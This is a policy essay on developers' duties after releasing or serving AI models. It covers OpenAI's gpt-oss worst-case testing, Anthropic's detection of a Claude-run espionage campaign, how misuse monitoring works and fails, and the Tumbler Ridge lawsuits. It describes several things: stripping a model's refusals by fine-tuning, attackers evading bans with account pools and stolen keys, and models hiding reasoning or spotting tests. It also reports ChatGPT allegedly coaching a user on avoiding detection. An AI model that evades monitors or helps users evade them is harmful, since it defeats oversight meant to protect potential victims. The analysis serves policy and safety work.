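Someone can still have custody of a model after its weights are released. OpenAI arranged for cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to offer gpt-oss. A company that runs the model for paying customers can see their requests, refuse them, change the model or stop offering it. It profits from the service and can foresee some misuse, so the argument for continuing duties applies to it even though it didn't train the model. That argument fails only when the person running the model is also the one misusing it, because then nobody else can intervene.

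### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI could do very little about gpt-oss after release, so it tried to find out beforehand how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this approach is flawed because a determined attacker will modify the model.

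They therefore played the part of an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, using specialised exercises and tools such as a web browser.

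OpenAI compared the results with a threshold it calls High. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's o3, which the company runs on its own servers, was below the threshold. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average.

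The hacking version hardly improved. It couldn't complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints, and neither could o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. When two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing, OpenAI added them to the comparison. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not advance the frontier much.

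Some of the test's weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. In particular, Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. Others make it look safer than it was. The specialised training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

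SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. This was more scrutiny than a company testing its own product usually invites, but OpenAI still chose the threshold, judged the result and made the decision.

The comparison with existing models is the part most easily abused. It makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release something slightly more capable than the last and truthfully say that it added little. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and warn that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

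### The return of the one-time decision

If OpenAI had misjudged GPT-3, it could have tightened the rules the next day. With gpt-oss, a few months of testing before release had to replace the monitoring and intervention that would otherwise have followed. So the publish-or-withhold framing fits an open-weight release rather well, though it leaves out much about a served model.

Deciding whether to release weights has become harder since 2025. Wallace and colleagues wrote then that every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached Critical, a level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This doesn't make the gpt-oss files more capable, but a developer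 with a model like Astra could not justify releasing its weights with the argument OpenAI used in 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, somebody could release an open model with Astra's September abilities between January and April 2027.

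The evidence for such a decision is getting less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. A developer that serves its model can partly make up for a bad test by watching what happens after release, so it depends much less on the test being right than a developer that releases the weights.

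### Does the duty reward letting go?

If developers could end their duties by releasing a model's weights, careful developers would be worse off. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One serves its model, pays people to look for misuse and gets blamed when they miss something. The other releases the weights, dismisses its monitoring staff and truthfully says it can no longer help.

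One reply draws on the laboratory rules for dangerous viruses, under which a laboratory may dispose of its stock safely but can't end its duties by leaving vials on the pavement. Custody of something dangerous normally comes with limits on how one may give it up, and there's no obvious reason to treat AI models differently. Releasing a model's weights therefore breaches the duty of custody unless the model is safe enough for strangers to have without any supervision.

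On this view, the developer still owes at least as much care, but must take nearly all of it before release. OpenAI accepted a similar view in its 2024 comment. It argued that developers of the most capable models should assess catastrophic risks however they plan to release the models. It added that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious person could modify it, since the developer may not be able to rely on safeguards around the model.

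This reply answers most of the objection, but not all. A company that releases weights after careful testing is responsible for what it could have foreseen at the time, while a company that serves a model is also responsible for what it learns later, which will probably be a great deal. Releasing weights therefore still gives a company some advantage, especially when a danger appears only after release, and the victims of that danger have no one to turn to.

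A developer can reduce this gap, because some duties don't require custody. It can watch public forums, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, and warn cloud hosts about a flaw. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it offered a $500,000 prize fund to people who found new safety problems and promised to publish a report on the results. If somebody finds a serious problem, OpenAI can announce it and stop distributing the model, but it can't repair the copies people already have. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls after a developer has lost control, but only at the right chokepoints.

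Companies also probably don't release weights mainly to escape duties. Serving a model brings in money, which was the first reason OpenAI gave for the GPT-3 API, and the known motives for gpt-oss were competition and new customers. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 describes no model as open-weight. Escaping duties could become a main motive if courts or governments made continuing duties expensive and imposed none on those who release weights. The remedy would be to impose strict duties before an open release as well, rather than to excuse the companies that keep control.

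Such a remedy would have to reach beyond the United States. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, according to Hedlin. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two goals.

### What could justify open weights

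Outside scrutiny is one of several serious possible justifications for giving up control of a model. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internals and publish their findings without asking the developer, whereas academics had to queue for access to GPT-3. OpenAI also avoided directly training gpt-oss's written reasoning, so that outsiders could study whether reading it helps to catch misbehaviour.

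Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to OpenAI or trust OpenAI's promises about storage. This answers the worry that monitoring intrudes on everyone to catch a few. Unfortunately, attackers also benefit when OpenAI can't see what they are doing.

The strongest argument for open models may be about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review). A company with continuing custody can refuse access to criminals, but also to competitors, journalists or whole countries. People who depend on a served model can use it only as long as its owner, and the government that regulates the owner, allow it.

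A developer can meet some of these needs without an open release. It can let outside researchers test the model without giving them a copy, as Shevlane suggests, and it can agree not to store a hospital's data. These substitutes are partial because the researchers still need permission and the hospital still has to trust the developer. Custody offers hardly any substitute to people who worry about the developer's power, because they object to the developer being able to switch the model off.

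The weight these benefits deserve depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's test suggested that gpt-oss would add little to the danger, so the benefits were probably enough to justify its release. They are much less convincing for a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself. Anthropic raised this objection in September 2026 to GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, calling it a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it sells closed models, but researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

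## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025: what monitoring finds and misses

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computers. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Claude is a served model, so Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. It was already looking for this kind of misuse, but it found the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

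### The campaign and the response

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

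Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic put their involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its results.

During the investigation Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that the company had also given technical details to its partners, including other leading AI developers (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

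Graham told the committee that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Anthropic banned the accounts over another ten days, so some may have kept working for as long as 24 days. Attacks that Anthropic couldn't confirm might have started earlier.

Banning the group's Claude accounts didn't remove intruders from the victims' networks, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to some of those networks over to other teams. Only the victims could end that access, so notifying them probably mattered at least as much as banning the hackers.

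### From a single request to a network of accounts

Graham said that software flagged the activity and people then investigated it. Monitoring has to start with software because no staff could read millions of conversations, and each later step adds new information.

The first step is an automatic classifier, which can check each request before the model responds and each answer before the user receives it. Checking both helps because an innocent-sounding question sometimes gets a dangerous answer. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists other things developers can check, including the model's internal activity and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. These checks are fast enough to prevent harm as well as detect it. By June 2026, Anthropic was using real-time checks on its most capable models to block requests for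 help with ransomware or mass data theft, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

A single exchange rarely reveals its purpose. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should be flagged instantly, but people who protect computer systems make such requests all day.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one conversation in 100,000 is part of an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Out of 10 million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 attack conversations but also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, so a company that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban innocent people.

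The second step is to analyse many conversations together, which reveals repetition, order and speed. One question about a weakness in a web server could come from a student, but the same question about dozens of companies' servers probably doesn't. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the espionage campaign eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could do by hand. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.)

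Repeated attempts can help the monitor as well as the attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds only about 7% of the time. But the monitor also gets ten chances to detect the attacker, and if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag would be 89%. The monitor gains this advantage only if the company keeps records that let it connect the attempts, which it can't do for customers whose data it has agreed not to store.

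It also works only if the attempts come from the same account. The third step is therefore to link accounts that belong to the same people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba who were collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against such operators, so Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind them and act against all of its accounts together.

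Software may establish that fifty accounts are working together without showing whether they belong to criminals or to a security firm hired to test a client's defences. In the fourth step, people review the evidence. Unlike the automatic checks, they can look beyond the company's own records. In the espionage case, Anthropic's staff compared the targets with the known interests of the Chinese government and noticed that the users kept office hours and observed Chinese holidays. They used Claude to help work through the enormous amount of data.

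A company can make this judgment easier by finding out in advance who its customers are. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets people who defend computer systems keep doing work that its safeguards might otherwise block. The programme is much like the customer checks at DNA companies.

The final step is to act, which can also produce new information. Once warned, a victim can search its network to find out what the attackers did there. Another developer that receives the technical details may find the same group on its service.

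Attackers learn from a ban that they have been noticed, so a company that acts immediately may lose its chance to find their other accounts. But if it waits, it knowingly lets the attack continue. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, which seems right when intrusions are already succeeding. A longer wait would be easier to defend if the attackers were still preparing.

### Studying use in aggregate

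A developer may also want to know how people in general use its model, without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic built a system for this, described in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, sets out the system's main stages.

Clio uses a language model to write a short note on some feature of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details. It then groups similar notes and removes groups with too few conversations or users (for example, fewer than 50 conversations). A model summarises each remaining group, and another check grades the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it protects privacy, with a low grade for one that contains names or locations. Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy so that analysts can browse them.

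Clio's developers say the system achieves high levels of both privacy and insight. By insight they mean describing what large numbers of people do, and a system can do that very accurately while missing nearly every serious attack. Clio removes small groups to protect people whose use is unusual, but a hacker's use is unusual too, so forty conversations about breaking into a particular kind of bank software could disappear from the results.

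Clio also relies on what users write, so if somebody gives a false reason for a request, a note about the request may repeat that reason. The privacy protection is imperfect, so there is a final check for personal details that the earlier stages missed.

Clio is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for catching anyone. If a new kind of fraud becomes common enough to form a group, the company can train a classifier to recognise it. But a company that studied its users only in aggregate could do nothing about a particular attack.

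### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign soon attracted criticism. Security researchers describing an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, traces such as web domains or file signatures that other organisations can search for on their networks. Anthropic's report did not include any. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described.

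Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks the AI had actually sped up or how often people had to step in. A security specialist known as djnn complained that little of the report could be verified and that it didn't explain who was at risk, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

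Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public.

This answers part of the complaint, since some defenders did get the evidence, and publishing indicators also tells the attackers what to change. But an organisation without an agreement couldn't check whether the same group had attacked it. Anthropic notified the victims it knew about, but public indicators are most useful to the victims it didn't know about. Its September 2026 report includes web domains and network addresses for several cases, so the company now seems to think wider sharing is often worth the risk.

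Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from such rules. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but not to think the campaign never happened. Anthropic says it informed victims, authorities and rival developers, any of whom could have contradicted it.

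How much the ban achieved depends on how much the AI contributed, which is in doubt. Klein agreed that people had done the hardest part, building the system that directed the model, and that they reviewed its output before it moved to the next stage. But Klein also thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If so, Claude greatly increased what a small team could do, and cutting off the team's access mattered. The ban achieved much less if ordinary hacking tools would have done nearly as well. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without more technical detail.

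### What the case proves

The campaign is still good evidence that custody makes a difference. Anthropic noticed the misuse because the requests passed through its systems, and it could cut off the group's access without anyone else's permission. OpenAI had made the same point in 2024 about hackers it found using its models. Custody also let Anthropic identify whom to warn.

The campaign is much weaker evidence that monitoring usually works. A company can report only the campaigns it finds, and even a company that caught one in fifty could publish an impressive account of that one.

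The group may also have been unusually easy to find. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was surprised that state hackers would use a leading American company's model when they could have built something of their own in private. She speculated that they might have wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that the group used an American model because it was the best available. In either case, hackers who care most about secrecy have a reason to avoid monitored models, so the ones a company catches may not be typical.

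The case also does not show that Anthropic was negligent. Nobody has established how quickly a careful company finds such campaigns, so it is hard to say whether one would have found this campaign in two days. Two weeks does sound slow when a model can make several requests a second, and the misuse was foreseeable in general terms. Graham's team had followed the hacking abilities of AI models since late 2022, and in June 2025 Anthropic had identified an earlier operation in which people directed the model more closely.

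### What misuse reports count

AI companies now publish regular accounts of the misuse they discover. These are useful for learning what attackers do, but less useful for judging how well the monitoring works.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these instead of multiplying so that working malware, for example, would still count even if it had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying the activity is, rather than how much harm it did.

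The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers were using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The study also included only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify what they did. It was therefore less likely to include attackers who left few traces, and couldn't include any whom Anthropic never noticed.

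One finding does help with the design of monitoring. The espionage group got the maximum score of 100, yet it used only about 30 recognised hacking techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number. A system that only counted suspicious techniques would therefore not have singled it out. The group differed from those accounts in how it combined the techniques into a largely automatic operation.

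Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. The company says these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it found, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. The report does give many figures for individual cases. For instance, one commercial propaganda network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which seem to have attracted few real readers.

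Some cases reveal gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside researchers. It also says it can no longer observe influence operations once they go live, and must rely on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened next.

Other attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that customers use to connect to the model, so their activity looked to Anthropic like the legitimate customer's. One group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. A lone political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Both cases occurred in 2026, after Anthropic had improved its detection in response to the espionage campaign. The customers could have helped by protecting their keys and watching for unexpected use, which is a reason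 not to put the whole duty to monitor on the developer.

Other companies look for misuse in different places. At the December hearing, Royal Hansen of Google said that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for ordinary tasks such as research and troubleshooting. Over the previous year, Google had found malware in active use that calls AI models while it runs, for example to disguise its own code. That October, OpenAI had reported on attackers who used its models to write simple malware, among other things. In 2026, Google published a threat tracker on attempts to copy models by collecting their answers.

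All such reports are limited because the number of cases a company finds depends on both how much misuse there is and how hard the company looks. If the number doubles, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. A company that barely looks will find few cases, and its service may appear safer than a more careful competitor's.

One way to get a better estimate is to start with cases that outsiders discover independently. Suppose police, journalists and victims uncover 20 operations that used a company's model, and the company already knew about 15 of them. The company is then probably catching around three-quarters of operations of that kind. This estimate may be too high, because clumsy attackers are easier for everyone to find, but it is still more informative than the number of bans. Another way is to have outside testers simulate attacks without telling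 the monitoring staff, then measure how many the staff catch and how long it takes. The testers know how many attacks they made, so they can also count the misses.

### How reliable monitoring is

Bengio and colleagues conclude that monitoring can prevent many potential harms but has "substantial limitations". Even several layers of safeguards can fail against an attack designed to break each layer. Models that act on their own are harder to oversee because they work quickly and in complicated environments. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a problem, but a model that developers then train on what they find there may learn to hide suspicious reasoning while behaving just as badly. This matters even more when the model itself misbehaves than when someone misuses it.

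They also note that there are few shared ways to measure how well safeguards perform in real use. This makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's, or to know whether either is improving.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar lack of agreement when it studied monitoring more broadly. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review. It covers whether systems work as expected after release, produce unforeseen outputs or have unexpected consequences, so deliberate misuse is only part of its subject. Rao, Keller and colleagues found that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that best practices, tested methods and even common terms are still "nascent and scattered". Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance.

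This makes it difficult to judge whether a company has taken reasonable care. We can usually compare a surgeon or an engineer with competent peers, but AI monitoring has hardly any established practice to compare with. If the standard is whatever most companies currently do, companies can lower it together by doing less.

### A reasonable effort or a result

A duty to monitor could be an obligation to make a proper effort or an obligation to achieve a result, a distinction French law draws. A doctor normally owes a patient competent treatment but doesn't promise a cure, while a haulier who agrees to deliver a parcel has to deliver it.

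There is a case for demanding a result. The developer profits from the service, while the organisations that hackers attack may never have used it or agreed to any risk, and can't inspect the developer's monitoring. If the duty is only to try, a company can defend itself by pointing to its classifiers and staff, even if they catch almost nothing.

But a duty to prevent all serious misuse would be unfair, because no known method can do it. Unlike someone looking after a parcel, the developer faces people who change their behaviour to avoid detection. Such a duty could also make monitoring worse. If every intrusion a company discovered counted as proof of its own failure, it would have a reason to look less carefully and to keep what it found secret. It might also read far more of its users' conversations than the danger justifies, or block anything that resembled hacking, including the work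 of people who defend hospitals and banks.

Developers should be held to a standard of reasonable effort against real-world attacks, and what counts as reasonable should depend on what their models can do. A company that serves a weak model may need only simple automatic checks. One whose model can do most of the work in a hacking campaign should also be able to link activity across conversations and accounts, and should have enough staff to investigate serious alerts at any hour. The standard should also rise with experience. No major developer can still claim that a largely automated espionage campaign is unlikely, as a company might have thought before September 2025.

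The duty can be strict for tasks that don't depend on outwitting an attacker. A company can always keep the records it has promised to keep, have a person look at an urgent alert within a fixed time, close an account once it has confirmed an attack, and tell the victims it has identified. Deciding when to report a user to the police is much harder than deciding whether to tell an organisation that somebody has broken into its network, because the evidence against the user is often ambiguous and the user has a claim to privacy.

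A regulator could also have outsiders run simulated attacks every few months and require the company to catch a certain share of them within a certain time, with harder tests for more capable models. The company wouldn't be liable for every clever attacker who got through, but it would have to show that its monitoring works against attacks of known difficulty. If it failed, it could no longer defend itself by citing how many people and classifiers it had.

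## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: must a developer warn the police?

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account because of what she wrote about gun violence. Some of its staff wanted to tell the police, but the company decided not to. It had only her words to go on, and its employees disagreed about what they meant. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign, by contrast, it could tell organisations that somebody had broken into their networks.

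### What OpenAI knew and did

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

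On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI gave the police the second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the first account, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

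OpenAI explained its decision in a letter of February 26 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for referring a user to the police.

By then OpenAI had lowered the threshold. Its new criteria allow for a user who never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack but may still be about to commit one. Experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

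This means that the information OpenAI had in June 2025 was enough for a referral under a rule the company itself considers workable. It doesn't prove that the original decision was careless, because everyone now judges the account knowing what its owner went on to do.

O'Leary also dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so some of it probably took place before the shooting. If OpenAI still had the records, it could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had recently banned for violence. Reviewing those accounts is far less work than monitoring every user, and a company should do it whenever it lowers its threshold.

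### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal followed on September 2, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province of British Columbia sued on September 21. All filed in California, where OpenAI is based, and accuse it of negligence. The victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter.

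The province's central claim is that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). No court has yet tested this or any other allegation in the table. The table draws on The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

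| Disputed point | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| The referral | Its investigators recommended telling the RCMP, and leaders refused twice | The account did not meet the threshold |
| Who decided | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved |
| The motive | Protecting the company's reputation and valuation | Neither played any part |
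| ChatGPT's conduct | It produced violent stories and discussed firearms and mass killing | It declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help more than 500 times |
| Updates in autumn 2025 | They made violent content easier to get | The user disliked them, said she would switch to another AI model, and cut her use by more than 90% |

The evidence on ChatGPT's conduct is better than the evidence on motives, because the conversations exist in writing. OpenAI wanted them sealed, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket order and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of specific guidance on weapons and explosives. AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that the logs quoted in the plaintiffs' new filings show ChatGPT repeatedly engaging with fantasies of mass violence. Van Rootselaar also told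 it that she had lost her previous account over violent content, and it coached her on avoiding detection.

The plaintiffs chose those passages, and OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. The parties are still arguing over how much of the full logs the public may see. OpenAI's count of refusals is also inconclusive, because a chatbot that refuses 1,800 times can still do serious harm with a few other answers.

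### No general duty to rescue

In early December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Under American negligence law, a court asks whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care before it asks whether the defendant was careless. If OpenAI owed no duty, the claims against it for staying silent fail, even if its decision was careless.

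The general rule favours OpenAI. People must take care not to injure others, but they usually have no legal duty to rescue a stranger or to stop one stranger from hurting another. In the standard classroom example, a passer-by sees a toddler face down in a shallow pond and walks on. Almost everyone thinks this is monstrous, but in most American states the parents would lose if they sued. Judges have been reluctant to require people to help, partly because it is hard to say where such a duty would stop or which of many bystanders would owe it.

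California's highest court applied the rule strictly in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), where young athletes had sued over sexual abuse by their coach. The court upheld the dismissal of their claim against the US Olympic Committee. It held that a plaintiff must first show a recognised exception to the no-duty rule, such as a special relationship. A court then considers how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the defendant was and how burdensome the harm would have been to prevent. These factors can only defeat a duty that the exception has already established. So under California law it isn't enough to show that OpenAI could foresee the violence and could easily have warned the police.

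The plaintiffs therefore need an exception, and three are relevant here.

### Special relationships

Some relationships create a duty to control a dangerous person or to protect a potential victim. Parents have such a relationship with their young children, jailers with their prisoners and schools with their pupils. The best-known case extended the duty to psychotherapists.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

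In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. Depending on the facts, this can mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The therapists objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court answered that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that a therapist who used it and guessed wrong would not be negligent.

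In a motion quoted by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Part of the dispute is whether the victims were identifiable. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of the shooter's messages mentioned neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened a particular child. A later California statute also limits therapists' liability for failing to warn to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

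An identifiable victim matters much less for a duty to tell the police than for a duty to warn the victim. A developer can't warn everyone in a province. The police, however, need to find the person making the threats, and OpenAI would probably have had an email address and other account details to give them. The rule in *Thompson* therefore doesn't fit this case well, though a court may still apply it.

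The other part concerns the relationship between the company and the user. A therapist examines a patient, has clinical training and can often start the process of committing a dangerous one to hospital. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, had never met this one and could do little more than close her account. But Judge Corley noted that the shooter had described herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist or nobody, and the company can read them. Still, courts have usually found special relationships where one party has real control over another or has accepted responsibility for them, so it will be difficult for the plaintiffs to establish one here.

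### Contributing to the danger

The no-duty rule protects bystanders, not people who help to create a danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car onto the central divider, and its driver died. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. California's highest court upheld the verdict against the station because its broadcast had created the risk.

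The plaintiffs can similarly argue that if ChatGPT encouraged the shooter or helped her to plan, OpenAI's product contributed to the danger, and OpenAI owed the victims reasonable care. Under a related principle, anyone who realises that they have created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable steps to stop it from causing harm, even if they were not at fault for creating it. Those steps could include calling the police.

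Of the three exceptions, this one is the best for the plaintiffs and has the most moral force. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus has a duty to take precautions because it created the hazard, and a company whose chatbot encourages a violent teenager is in much the same position.

But timing complicates the argument. The coaching on how to avoid detection came after the ban. It can't be the reason why OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, which depends on what ChatGPT had contributed by then. What happened on the second account is better evidence for other failures, namely how the model behaved and why OpenAI didn't notice that she was back. (Plaintiffs may also treat a chatbot as a defective product, as a bereaved mother did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which is a separate area of law.)

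OpenAI can also argue that the shooter would have done the same without ChatGPT. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, so the chatbot was not her only outlet. But OpenAI, Roblox and the people around her may each have seen a different warning sign. Usually only the police can put such signs together, which is a good reason to tell them about a case that looks ambiguous to one company.

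Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence because it generally requires knowing and substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their platforms and failing to remove it. The plaintiffs here can argue that their case is different because ChatGPT generates its own words instead of carrying other people's.

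### Taking on the task of protection

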